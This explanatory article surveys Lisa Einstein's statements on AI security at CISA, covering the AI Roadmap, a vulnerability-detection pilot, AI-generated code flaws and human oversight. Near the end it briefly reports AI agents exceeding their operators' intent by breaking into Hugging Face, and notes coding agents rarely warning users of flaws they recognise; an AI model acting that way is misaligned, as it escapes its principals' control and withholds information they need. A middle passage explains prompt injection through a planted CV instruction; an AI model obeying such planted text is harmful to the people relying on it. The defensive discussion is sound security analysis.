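# Lisa Einstein's public statements on AI security at CISA

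## Who is Lisa Einstein, and where has she spoken about AI security?

Lisa Einstein is a technologist who led work on artificial intelligence at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). She joined as senior adviser for AI in 2023. In August 2024 she became the agency's first chief AI officer, the senior official who coordinates its use of AI and manages the risks, and she resigned in February 2025. In these posts she spoke at industry conferences, talked to the press and gave official statements. Most of what she said survives only as short quotations in other people's articles.

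CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the cyber defence of federal civilian agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banking and communications. Private companies own most of that infrastructure in the US, so CISA works largely through advice, warnings and voluntary partnerships.

AI concerns CISA because defenders can use it to spot intrusions and find weak points in software, attackers can use it too, and AI systems are themselves software that has to be secured. CISA's planning documents call all of this "AI security". According to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024), the agency had for years used AI to analyse threat data, process reports of security flaws and take malware apart. Banks, water systems and power operators were also asking CISA more often for advice on safely adding AI to their systems.

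### Posts and training

FedScoop (2024) reported that Einstein joined CISA in 2022. That year she became executive director of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the agency's director. She became senior adviser for AI in 2023 and held both posts for a time. Conference organisers still listed her under both titles in 2024.

As senior adviser, Einstein worked on CISA's plan for AI and on two projects that followed from it. She led the first, a pilot required by President Biden's executive order on AI to test how well AI tools detect software vulnerabilities. The results went to the White House in the week of her promotion. The second was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined incident to rehearse who would do what. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page dates it to 13 June 2024 and describes it as the federal government's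 first such exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and brought together 50 representatives of government and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Gizmodo's *America's Cyber Security Agency Picks Its First Head of AI*.

CISA announced Einstein's appointment as chief AI officer on 1 August 2024, and she held the post for about six months. Biden's order required several federal agencies to appoint such an officer, but CISA was not one of them and chose to create the post. Axios reported that Einstein would use it to set up an office focused on how CISA and critical infrastructure operators could best use AI.

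*Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes Einstein as the university's first student to earn a dual master's degree in computer science (concentrating in AI) and international policy (specialising in cyber policy and security). At Stanford, before she made AI policy, she helped develop speech recognition models for three West African languages. Black Hat's speaker page, *Lisa Einstein*, also lists research on trust and safety engineering and on algorithms to support decisions in humanitarian evacuations.

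### The AI Roadmap

The main document from her time as senior adviser is the CISA AI Roadmap, which the agency published in November 2023 to cover 2023 and 2024. Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, which gave CISA several tasks on AI. The roadmap combines those tasks with others the agency chose itself (CISA, 2023).

The Roadmap assumes that AI systems are software and that basic software security practices still apply to them, even where they differ from older programs. Earlier manufacturers sold products without building in security and left customers to deal with the results. CISA expected the same to happen with AI, and its solution was secure by design, a principle it was already promoting for other software. Under this principle, manufacturers build security into a product before selling it and take responsibility for their customers' security.

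The agency divided the work into five "lines of effort":

1. Responsibly use AI to support CISA's mission. The agency would set rules for its own use of AI, keep an inventory of those uses, and test AI tools for finding vulnerabilities in critical government software. The pilot that Einstein led belongs here.
2. Assure AI systems. CISA would write guidance on buying, building and running AI securely. It would also put an AI vulnerability through its existing process for coordinated disclosure, by which people who find a flaw report it so that the maker can fix it before it becomes public.
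3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI. Here the plan called for tabletop exercises and for a new AI effort inside the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies for sharing information and planning responses.
4. Collaborate and communicate on AI with other agencies, international partners and the public. Much of this meant drafting guidance jointly with other governments.
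5. Expand AI expertise in the workforce. CISA would recruit interns, fellows and staff who knew AI, and train existing employees in its legal and ethical side as well as the technical one.

The plan gives few ways to tell whether it worked. For the third line of effort, CISA proposed counting the publications and engagements that raised awareness of AI risks. That count measures activity and would not show whether any power company became safer. For the fifth, the proposed measure was an increase in AI expertise among staff. CISA described the measures as notional, admitted that good ones were hard to find, and promised more specific ones in its annual operating plans.

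AI researchers and security specialists use some of the same words differently, and "assurance" is the main example. In the AI literature that the Roadmap cites, assurance is a process applied throughout a system's life to ensure that its results are valid, explainable to a layman, unbiased and fair. Among security specialists, it is a measure of confidence that a system's protections enforce the rules they are supposed to. CISA meant both wherever it wrote "assurance" without qualification, so an AI system that resists every intruder but treats its users unfairly would not meet its definition. In ordinary use, AI assurance means testing and evaluating a system to give grounds for confidence that it is safe and secure and works as intended.

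"Red teaming" also means different things in cybersecurity and AI. A cybersecurity red team tries to get into an organisation's network and provoke a response from its defenders. An AI red team attacks an AI system to find harmful or discriminatory outputs and unintended behaviour, as well as security flaws.

### Which CISA texts are hers

Accounts differ on how large a role Einstein played in the Roadmap. *Lisa Einstein*, her biography page at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), credits her with leading the document's development and implementation. FedScoop described her role as central, and Axios wrote that she "helped craft" the Roadmap. The document names no author. These accounts can all be true, since a person can lead the drafting of a document that many others write, and it seems safe to treat the Roadmap as a project she ran.

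That makes it good evidence of what she worked on but much weaker evidence of what she thought. The executive order fixed part of the content in advance. In the Roadmap's objectives, the agency also committed to keeping its strategy and priorities in line with government-wide policy, which leaves limited room for one adviser's opinions. And because the plan records what the agency undertakes to do, Einstein could have carried out all of it while privately thinking that some lines of effort mattered far more than others, or that one of them was a mistake.

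CISA's other publications on AI from this period raise the same difficulty. The agency issued its account of the tabletop exercise and its fact sheet on the vulnerability pilot in its own name. A search for posts on CISA's website under Einstein's byline found none, although it could have missed an old one. Jonathan Spring, who was her deputy, and Divjot Singh Bawa wrote the agency's post on AI red teaming. She may well have agreed with all of it, but the argument is theirs, and quoting it as hers would be a mistake.

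Einstein's public statements sometimes closely resemble the agency's. At the Black Hat conference in August 2024, she compared the rush to sell AI with earlier software that companies had shipped without security in mind, which is close to the Roadmap's opening argument. She may have contributed the comparison to the Roadmap, or she may have picked it up from colleagues who had argued for secure by design before she took the AI post. Either way, she chose to make it publicly and under her own name, which the Roadmap alone could not show.

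### Her known appearances

All of Einstein's conference talks and interviews with confirmed dates took place between May and October 2024. None are from 2023, when CISA wrote the Roadmap, or from her last months in office.

The earliest is a fireside chat, an informal on-stage interview, on 6 May 2024 at the AI Summit of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing. The summit took place alongside the RSA Conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry. Einstein spoke with Caleb Sima, chair of the Alliance's AI Safety Initiative. The RSA Conference agenda lists the chat at 1:50 pm and the next session at 2:15 pm, so it lasted at most 25 minutes if the day ran on schedule.

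The topic of the session is not entirely clear. The Cloud Security Alliance advertised it as a conversation about threats to cloud computing and strategies for securing it, but released the recording on 22 May as *CISA AI Roadmap Fireside Chat with Lisa Einstein and Caleb Sima* (2024). The later title is probably the better guide, because whoever chose it could have watched the session first. Rempe (2025), in *CSA Summit at RSAC 2024 Highlight*, posted the video again in April 2025 to advertise that year's summit, with a line about the themes of the whole 2024 event but nothing about this session. Neither posting includes a transcript or summary, and none has surfaced elsewhere. This is the only occasion on which Einstein is known to have spoken specifically about the Roadmap, so an account in her own words would help a good deal in establishing which parts of the plan she cared about most.

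In July 2024 Einstein was at the Homeland Security and Defense Forum in Washington, where CISA took the photograph of her that Axios later published. The date may have been 10 July, when the Forum held a cybersecurity symposium. The Forum released a panel from that day as a podcast, but the CISA speaker on it was Bob Costello, the agency's chief information officer. No podcast with Einstein as a guest has been found, nor has any record of what she said at the Forum.

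An Axios article of 1 August 2024, the day of her appointment, quotes Einstein on how the work would be organised. She wanted to "empower every single person within CISA to understand their role" in AI security, and she described the new post as a way to "institutionalize" what the agency was already doing. CISA's press release of the same day uses the same verb for the same purpose, so even to a reporter she was partly giving the agency's prepared line. The article doesn't quote her on how AI systems fail or how anyone should test them.

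The press release includes a longer statement in her name. In it she said that AI tools could speed up CISA's work if everyone involved put safety, security and trustworthiness first. CISA's text refers to avoiding harms from the "misapplication or abuse" of AI tools, but the version Gizmodo printed has "failure or abuse". The difference is small but meaningful, because misapplication is the user's fault, while failure can result from a problem with the tool itself. However, a press office may have supplied both words, so neither is a sound basis for firm conclusions.

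Five days later, on Tuesday 6 August, Einstein spoke at the AI Summit at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Mitchell (2024) reported in *CISA, DARPA officials see cyber advantages among the risks* that Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was also on the programme, and that CISA and DARPA officials discussed both the benefits of AI for security and the danger of rushing unvetted products to market. TechInformed quoted Einstein on what she called "the AI gold rush". Mitchell gives her new title, but the TechInformed article and the conference's speaker page still call her a senior adviser, presumably because she had been promoted only days earlier.

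Her last two known appearances were both on 9 October 2024. At the AI Summit of the chip maker NVIDIA, she spoke about AI in cyber defence, and some of her remarks survive. She also joined a panel called "Strengthening National Security Through AI" at Predict 2024, the conference of the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute published photographs of her on stage at Predict with three other speakers, but not her remarks.

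## What did she say AI developers must do before they release a product?

At the Black Hat AI Summit in August 2024, Einstein said that AI developers should test their products for safety and security before selling them and treat that work as a core business priority. Only a few sentences of her remarks survive, in two reporters' accounts.

SiliconANGLE's *Defense leads in race to secure AI* (2024) quoted Einstein's concern about people "rushing to get AI products to market without safety and security testing". She called this "the AI gold rush" and, according to TechInformed, compared it to how companies had sold earlier software. In response, she wanted developers to "treat safety, security and reliability as a core business priority".

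CISA's Roadmap says that when manufacturers neglected security, their customers carried the burden. This step in the argument does not appear in her surviving remarks. A customer who buys insecure software has to patch it, defend it and pay for any breach, while the seller keeps the revenue and has little reason to slow down. Another speaker at the summit, Dave DeWalt, chief executive of the investment firm NightDragon, gave figures that fit her premise. He said that investors had put $67 billion into AI over the previous year and about $300 million into securing it.

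Her exact wording is uncertain. SiliconANGLE quotes her as saying that people are not "really clear about the ways that security can be brought in", while TechInformed's version is "fully clear about how security implications are brought in". At least one reporter was probably paraphrasing inside quotation marks. The substance is more certain, since Mitchell also reported concern at the summit about a "rush to market".

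Einstein's main example was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world. Airports came to a halt and medical facilities went back to pen and paper. She pointed out that the cause was "a failure in the design and implementation", not an attack.

The CrowdStrike example shows that even a security company can do worldwide harm by releasing a product that does not work, which may be why Einstein put reliability on her list. In the Roadmap's vision statement, CISA had asked AI developers to prioritise only the security of their products, so a company that tested only against hackers could meet that request without meeting Einstein's.

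She is not on record about which tests a developer should run, who should run them, or what result should stop a release.

### Code that AI writes

At the Predict conference in October 2024, Einstein said that software assurance by people still matters when AI models write programs, because the models learn from existing code written by people who were bad at security.

There was already evidence that AI-written code was often insecure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues had found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the coding assistant Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios, though studies of programmers working with such assistants partly conflicted.

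The security company Veracode has run the same test repeatedly since July 2025. Veracode gives models ordinary programming tasks that don't mention security, then checks the code for four kinds of flaw. The average pass rate was 55% in the first report and 56% in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, which covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. In October 2026 the average rose to 62% across 18 models, and Veracode reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the best score at 73%.

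That gain is narrow. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the July and October results for each flaw:

- Weak cryptography stayed at about 87%.
- SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field, stayed at about 83%.
- Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view, went from 15% to only 18%.

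Log injection, the planting of false entries in a program's records, therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Vonk also noted that Veracode did not give the number of tasks per category in its announcement, so small shifts are hard to interpret.

Models have improved much faster at writing code that works than at writing secure code. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reported a study in which Ilya Kabanov tested four models on 200 tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study and said it had no influence on the design or conclusions. Veracode and Checkmarx both sell products that find such flaws, but academics without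 that commercial interest reach a similar view. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, found vulnerabilities in the output of all seven models they tested, most of them critical or high in severity.

These figures probably overstate how often everyday AI-written code is flawed, because testers pick tasks where flaws are easy to make. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public repositories whose authors had credited AI tools. They found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python.

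Einstein's explanation, that models picked up bad habits from people, is harder to test. If it were complete, AI and human code should have similar weaknesses. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects and had AI models write their own versions from the descriptions. An automated scanner flagged more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions in Python and Java. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human versions had more high-severity problems. Most of the models were fairly old, and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that code is vulnerable. Even so, the models don't seem to be simply reproducing human mistakes.

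The best evidence for something like her mechanism comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested coding agents, which explore a project's files and then write code for it. In 20 cases from real C and C++ projects, they removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked each agent to replace it. Each agent did this in two versions of the project, identical except that similar code elsewhere was secure in one and insecure in the other. The researchers then ran an input known to trigger the original flaw.

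All five models produced a smaller share of secure solutions when the surrounding code was insecure. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised that model to 100% in the secure version but only 68% in the insecure one. In a separate test of 96 web applications, where the neighbouring programs were unrelated to the task, the effect was much smaller, with insecure neighbours causing a drop of 3.4 points compared with working alone.

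These agents were copying from files in front of them, while Einstein was talking about what models learn in training. Her worry still applies, because each flaw an agent copies becomes an example for the next agent. Agents also write a lot of code. Google reported in April 2026 that they generate 75% of its new code.

The evidence for her conclusion that people must do the checking is more mixed. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own flawed code, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Unless asked, they rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Somebody has to require a review and act on it, but a person doesn't have to find every flaw.

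### What CISA meant by assurance and testing

CISA's documents are more specific than Einstein's remarks. In the Roadmap, CISA extended secure by design to AI and asked manufacturers to be transparent and accountable, and to make security a top business priority. Lai and Spring gave more specific engineering requirements in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post on the agency's website. They wrote that a product should be secure out of the box, with little or no extra configuration or cost. Programs that open AI model files should block any untrusted code hidden in them, and flaws in AI systems should get the same kind of public identifiers as other software flaws.

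By "assurance" CISA meant valid and fair results as well as working protections. Under the Roadmap's line of effort on assuring AI systems, it promised to:

- assess how adopting AI could expose critical infrastructure to failures and attacks;
- check that tools for producing a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, also cover AI;
- develop ways to harden and test AI systems, and add their flaws to the National Vulnerability Database;
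- write guidance on security testing and red teaming, particularly for open-source software.

Nearly all of this is work for CISA. The agency proposed to measure success by whether more organisations followed its guidance. The plan gave it no way to stop a developer who ignored the guidance from releasing a product.

The agency's fullest account of testing is *AI Red Teaming*, published in November 2024 by Einstein's deputy Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa. *AI Red Teaming* defines its subject as a third-party safety and security evaluation of an AI system, and places it within testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the established family of methods for checking software. Verification checks whether a program meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. Spring and Bawa argue that because AI systems are software, testing them belongs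 inside software TEVV, and AI evaluators should build on four decades of experience instead of starting again.

At Black Hat, Brandon Dixon of Microsoft described a company board that has every generative AI feature red teamed before customers get it. If Microsoft's own staff do that work, it doesn't meet Spring and Bawa's definition of red teaming, which requires a third party, but it would fit the broader definition that CISA had used in the Roadmap.

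Spring and Bawa draw three parallels in response to people who think AI needs its own kind of testing. The first concerns safety, which was a problem in software long before chatbots. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce and to trace to particular lines of code.

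They then discuss validity and reliability. Automated braking has to work on slick roads and when pedestrians appear unexpectedly, so its designers already test how the software handles unforeseen situations.

The last parallel, that ordinary software is "fundamentally probabilistic" too, is weaker. Race conditions do occur unpredictably. But the authors also cite a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, in which changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker control of the machine. That is evidence of fragility rather than randomness. They also invoke Rice's theorem, by which no general method can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of every possible program, but engineers can still prove such things about a particular program.

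Spring and Bawa accept that AI testing needs new tools and benchmarks, but see no difference large enough to justify a drastically different approach.

### Is AI security just software security?

Many security problems in AI products are familiar. At Black Hat in 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz described breaking into the online AI services of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. They gained access to millions of public and private models before the companies fixed the flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a CISA slide deck from the following week, Harrison (2024) listed a leak of ChatGPT payment data through a bug in open-source software and a compromised component of PyTorch, a machine learning library. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Chuck Herrin of the security firm F5 told the same conference a year later that companies with generative AI have at least five times as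 many API endpoints, the points at which programs connect to each other. Patching, checking components and restricting access help with problems like these.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's AI tool to approve the candidate. It resembles SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that this resemblance is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore thinks that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should limit the damage it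 can do.

Behaviour that a model has learned from data poses a similar difficulty, because engineers cannot fix it by correcting a line of code, as they can with a conventional flaw. Sun and colleagues found that warning agents against copying bugs also made them benefit less from good examples, so the warning did not affect only the insecure patterns.

A system is also harder to verify without a full specification. The designers of a braking system can state what the car should do, but nobody can list every correct answer for a general-purpose assistant. A coding agent told to match a project's existing style may have to choose between following that instruction and writing secure code, and the developer may never have said which matters more.

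CISA had already answered objections of this kind before David C wrote, stating on its AI page that "fundamental security practices still apply". Lai and Spring concede that some problems are specific to AI, such as altered images that make a car misread the road. They argue that these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because until then an attacker can change the model's output through an ordinary vulnerability.

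That is a good argument about what to fix first, but it does not remove the problem. Someone who plants instructions in a CV doesn't need a conventional software vulnerability, so a company could do everything on Lai and Spring's list and still be exposed. Even so, most of David C's advice is conventional security engineering: giving the model few privileges when it reads strangers' text, constraining its actions with ordinary code, and keeping logs. These practices work better on the system around the model than on the model itself.

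Einstein's comparison still holds fairly well despite this dispute, because it was about how companies behave, not how the technology works. David C draws the same lesson from history. Developers built SQL databases into websites for years without dealing with injection, and defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. He says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Validation in Spring and Bawa's sense could show this before release, by finding the product unfit for its purpose.

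## How did she weigh AI's value for cyber defence against its limits and risks?

Einstein expected AI to help CISA make critical systems "safer, more reliable, and more capable", but only if people built and used it carefully. She applied that condition to both the "development and deployment" of AI tools in her appointment statement, which CISA published. It therefore applies to organisations that use AI, including CISA, as well as to the developers she addressed at Black Hat.

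She gave those organisations more practical advice at the NVIDIA AI Summit in October 2024. She said that AI tools are "not magic" and that they need mature security processes and a human in the loop, a person who reviews or approves the tool's output before it takes effect. She also advised organisations to start from the problem they want to solve, not the tool.

A company without mature processes gains little from a better detector. If nobody keeps a list of its servers, an AI tool may find a serious flaw in a program, but the company still won't know which machines to fix. Starting from the problem also makes buyers check whether an older, cheaper tool would work as well, a step that buyers of new technology often skip.

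### Taking malware apart

One of CISA's longer-standing uses of AI is a machine-learning system that helps its analysts reverse-engineer malicious code. Attackers usually distribute malware in the form that a computer runs, without the source code that a programmer could read. An analyst has to work backwards from the file to find out what it does, such as which data it steals and which servers it contacts. Doing this by hand takes detailed knowledge of file formats and operating systems. Machine-learning tools for malware analysis instead learn patterns from large collections of files, and engineers can use much the same method for a Windows program as for a PDF.

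The analyst still has to judge what the attacker was trying to do, whether the tool's analysis of the code is correct, and whether anyone needs a warning. Mistakes at this stage can spread, because other defenders act on what CISA tells them. In May 2026, CyberScoop reported that Lauren Wind, the agency's acting deputy chief technology officer, wanted to automate work in areas such as HR and finance so that analysts could concentrate on "the things that matter, like malware".

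A reviewer can catch only some of an AI tool's errors if nobody knows what data the tool learned from. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that CISA had applied some but not all of the key practices for overseeing its use of AI in cybersecurity. GAO made eight recommendations to the Department of Homeland Security, which agreed with all of them. One was to document the sources of the data and make sure the data were reliable. Another was to check the department's inventory of AI uses, because officials had not verified that the entries were AI.

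### The vulnerability detection pilot

The best support for Einstein's caution comes from the pilot she led under Biden's executive order. CISA ran it from late 2023 to early 2024, and the report is dated 26 July 2024.

According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, a short fact sheet, the team wanted to know whether detection products that use AI work better than products that don't. It narrowed the trial in four ways:

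- The task had to have a clear and testable definition of accuracy.
- The AI had to fit into a service that CISA already offered.
- Newer kinds of AI product, such as those using large language models, were the main focus.
- Each product had to be available by 31 December 2023.

The team tried the tools in security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. Nobody has a complete list of a working network's flaws, so testers can't count all the ones a tool misses. They can do so in a controlled environment where they know the flaws in advance, but the conditions may be unrealistically tidy.

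CISA concluded that AI was best used to supplement and enhance existing detection tools, not to replace them. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new tool, and the improvement "may be negligible". Some tools also behaved unpredictably, in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

The fact sheet gives no detection rates, product names or number of tests, so a reader can't tell whether the AI products nearly matched the older ones or fell far short. The published findings cover only detection, although the order also covered fixing vulnerabilities. CISA limited its claims to the tools of the time, adding that AI tools were "improving constantly" and that it would keep testing them.

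Einstein's advice at the NVIDIA summit, ten weeks after the report, is close to what someone would conclude from this pilot. A person needs to check a tool that behaves unpredictably, and it makes little sense to start with one that offers negligible gains. The pilot probably shaped her view, though she may have already held it.

### AI risks to infrastructure

CISA's concerns about AI in critical infrastructure fall into three groups. Attackers can use AI, they can attack AI systems, and AI systems can fail without any attacker. *CISA AI Overview*, a 2024 slide deck, illustrates attackers' use of AI with a report of malware built with ChatGPT that got past a computer's security software. For attacks on AI systems, it describes deceptive inputs that make a model behave unexpectedly. The CrowdStrike outage, which Einstein discussed at Black Hat, shows how much harm a failure without an attacker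 could do, although AI did not cause it.

A power company that installs an AI system to watch its network may catch more intrusions, including those that attackers carry out with AI. But attackers can also deceive the system, and it can fail by itself. Whether the company is safer overall depends on how much control it gives the system and whether staff can run the plant without it.

Biden's order required the federal agencies responsible for each part of critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI there at least once a year, and CISA coordinated the work on risks that cross sectors. Separate assessments make sense because the consequences of an error depend on the sector. A false alarm at a bank might delay a payment, while a wrong command at a water plant could interrupt a city's supply.

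The first round was due in January 2024, and Einstein said in October that the second was due in January 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the requirement. It is unclear whether the agencies had finished the second round by then.

### How much have the tools improved?

In October 2024 Einstein said that no AI agent yet did all of CISA's cyber defence. That is still true in late 2026. In MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Expand AI Use to Speed Testing, Streamline Security*, Bob Costello, CISA's chief information officer, said in November 2025 that the agency had started by using AI for back-office work and document summaries. He now wanted it to speed up penetration testing, in which staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Six months later another CISA official told CyberScoop that the agency was "still kind of in our infancy" with AI.

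But AI could fail the test set by her remark and still transform much of the work, and the conclusions of the 2024 pilot have not held up well. *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a CISA team was running Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on the source code of federal software, and that this had already turned up multiple vulnerabilities. The work is close to a follow-up to Einstein's pilot, although the report doesn't compare Mythos with conventional tools. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, CISA did not receive initial access to the model when other agencies did, and it never replaced Einstein as chief AI officer.

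AI can now also help to show that flaws are absent. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within set limits, whereas ordinary testing looks for failures on only some inputs. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs in the libraries that had gone undetected for years. The researchers argue that the standard defences "are no longer sufficient" because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs.

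The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points (places where existing test programs feed data into the libraries) and apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will exit normally without a crash or memory error. A library could meet that standard and still give a stranger access to private files if its designers got the access rules wrong.

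The clearest test of defenders so far came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Attackers could use them to take over a server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP.

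The foundation released patches on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes how governments and companies took dozens of websites offline while they installed the patches. OpenAI, whose technology helped find the flaws, said that to its knowledge AI had discovered them before attackers did.

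Most organisations avoided serious harm. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The low damage can't settle this, because it is consistent with both an exaggerated threat and a real one that operators dealt with in time.

### Which of her advice still applies?

The pilot advised using AI only alongside existing detection tools, and warned that analysts might spend a long time learning a tool for little gain. Both findings depended most on the weakness of the products. An organisation that still relied on these findings in late 2026 would probably be making a mistake. It should repeat the comparison, as CISA said it would.

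Her advice about mature processes matters more now. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that during the PHP emergency, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to check that it was installed. Arghire adds that many servers were running outdated versions. AI had done the difficult work of finding the flaws, but many operators lacked an accurate list of their own software.

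The same thing is happening to the institutions that handle vulnerability reports. The CVE Program gives publicly known software flaws their standard identifiers, through organisations it authorises to write the records. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* warns that AI companies may find flaws at a scale and speed that the program's processes were not designed to absorb, and proposes a special role for those companies. The federal government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes its purpose as coordinating how government and industry validate, disclose and fix the flaws that AI finds.

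Whether a human should stay in the loop is harder to settle. One argument for faster automation is that when attacks begin four days before a patch exists, waiting for someone to approve a fix leaves systems exposed for longer. Another is the volume of code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that people can review only so much, so machines will have to check the rest as AI writes more of it. In the company's method, people define once how to generate the requirements for a whole class of tasks, and software then checks each result against them. The company reports that this made one kind of verification 350 times faster than doing it by hand.

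Human reviewers also make mistakes. People looked at the PHP bugs in 2024 and wrongly concluded that they were harmless. A reviewer with too many alerts may approve whatever the tool recommends, which adds delay without much safety.

The case for human review is that a fast system can do the wrong thing quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty update did so much damage because it reached many computers in a short time. AI agents can also go beyond what their operators intended, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

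As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove, which is still up to people. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, which discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to write a formal description of a piece of software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but a proof covers only the model and the specification that someone wrote down. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, just as Theorem has an interest in automation. But Theorem's method also starts with a person deciding what counts as correct, so the two companies are not far apart on this point.

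Einstein's argument therefore holds up better for some decisions than for others. People still need to decide what a system must do and judge how much damage an error could cause. Requiring them to approve every finding or patch is much harder to defend than it was in 2024, at least where mistakes are easy to reverse. A company could let software patch an ordinary web server automatically and restore the old version if something broke. At a water plant, where a bad update might stop the pumps, it would make sense to keep requiring an engineer's approval despite the delay.

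## Whom did she want to do the work, in government and in industry?

Einstein wanted AI security to become part of everyone's job at CISA and at the companies it advises. She saw her post as a temporary way to achieve this.

### Why CISA created the post

Einstein told Axios that CISA created the post, which Biden's order didn't require, because AI was "important enough for CISA's mission" to need a senior leader. TechInformed reported that she gave a more practical reason at Black Hat, saying CISA wanted someone with technical knowledge to coordinate its AI projects and keep its internal work consistent with the advice it gave to others.

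That consistency matters because CISA both uses AI and tells other organisations how to use it. Staff who have watched a detection tool behave unpredictably, as happened in the 2024 pilot, can warn a power company that is about to buy one. If those staff work in a different division from the people who advise power companies, the warning may never reach the company.

Einstein didn't think a chief AI officer had to sit on an organisation's board. She wanted that person present when the organisation made decisions about AI, along with the heads of information technology and security, the lawyers, and the privacy and data officers. The officer could then object to a bad purchase, but TechInformed does not report Einstein asking for the officer to have the power to stop one.

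Her plan to set up an AI office is in slight tension with her wish to give every employee a role in AI security, but the office was supposed to become unnecessary. She said that if she did her job well, CISA would no longer need a chief AI officer within ten years, and having one would be "like employing a chief electricity officer".

The comparison works only up to a point. Office workers can use electricity safely without understanding it because wiring codes, circuit breakers and trained electricians protect them. If AI goes the same way, most employees will need to know less than Einstein suggested, though a smaller group of specialists will still need to know a lot. Electrical sockets also change very slowly, whereas CISA's findings about AI detection tools were out of date within about two years, so staff training would have to be ongoing.

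### Finding people who know AI

Axios and TechInformed do not quote Einstein on how to recruit AI specialists, nor does the government technology news site Nextgov/FCW in its account of her departure. The detailed hiring plan comes from CISA, in the part of the Roadmap on AI expertise.

CISA planned to start with its existing employees. It would find those who knew AI, connect them in a "community of practice", and keep a contact in each division that led AI work. This part of the plan comes closest to Einstein's hope of giving everyone a role. All employees would also get continuing training.

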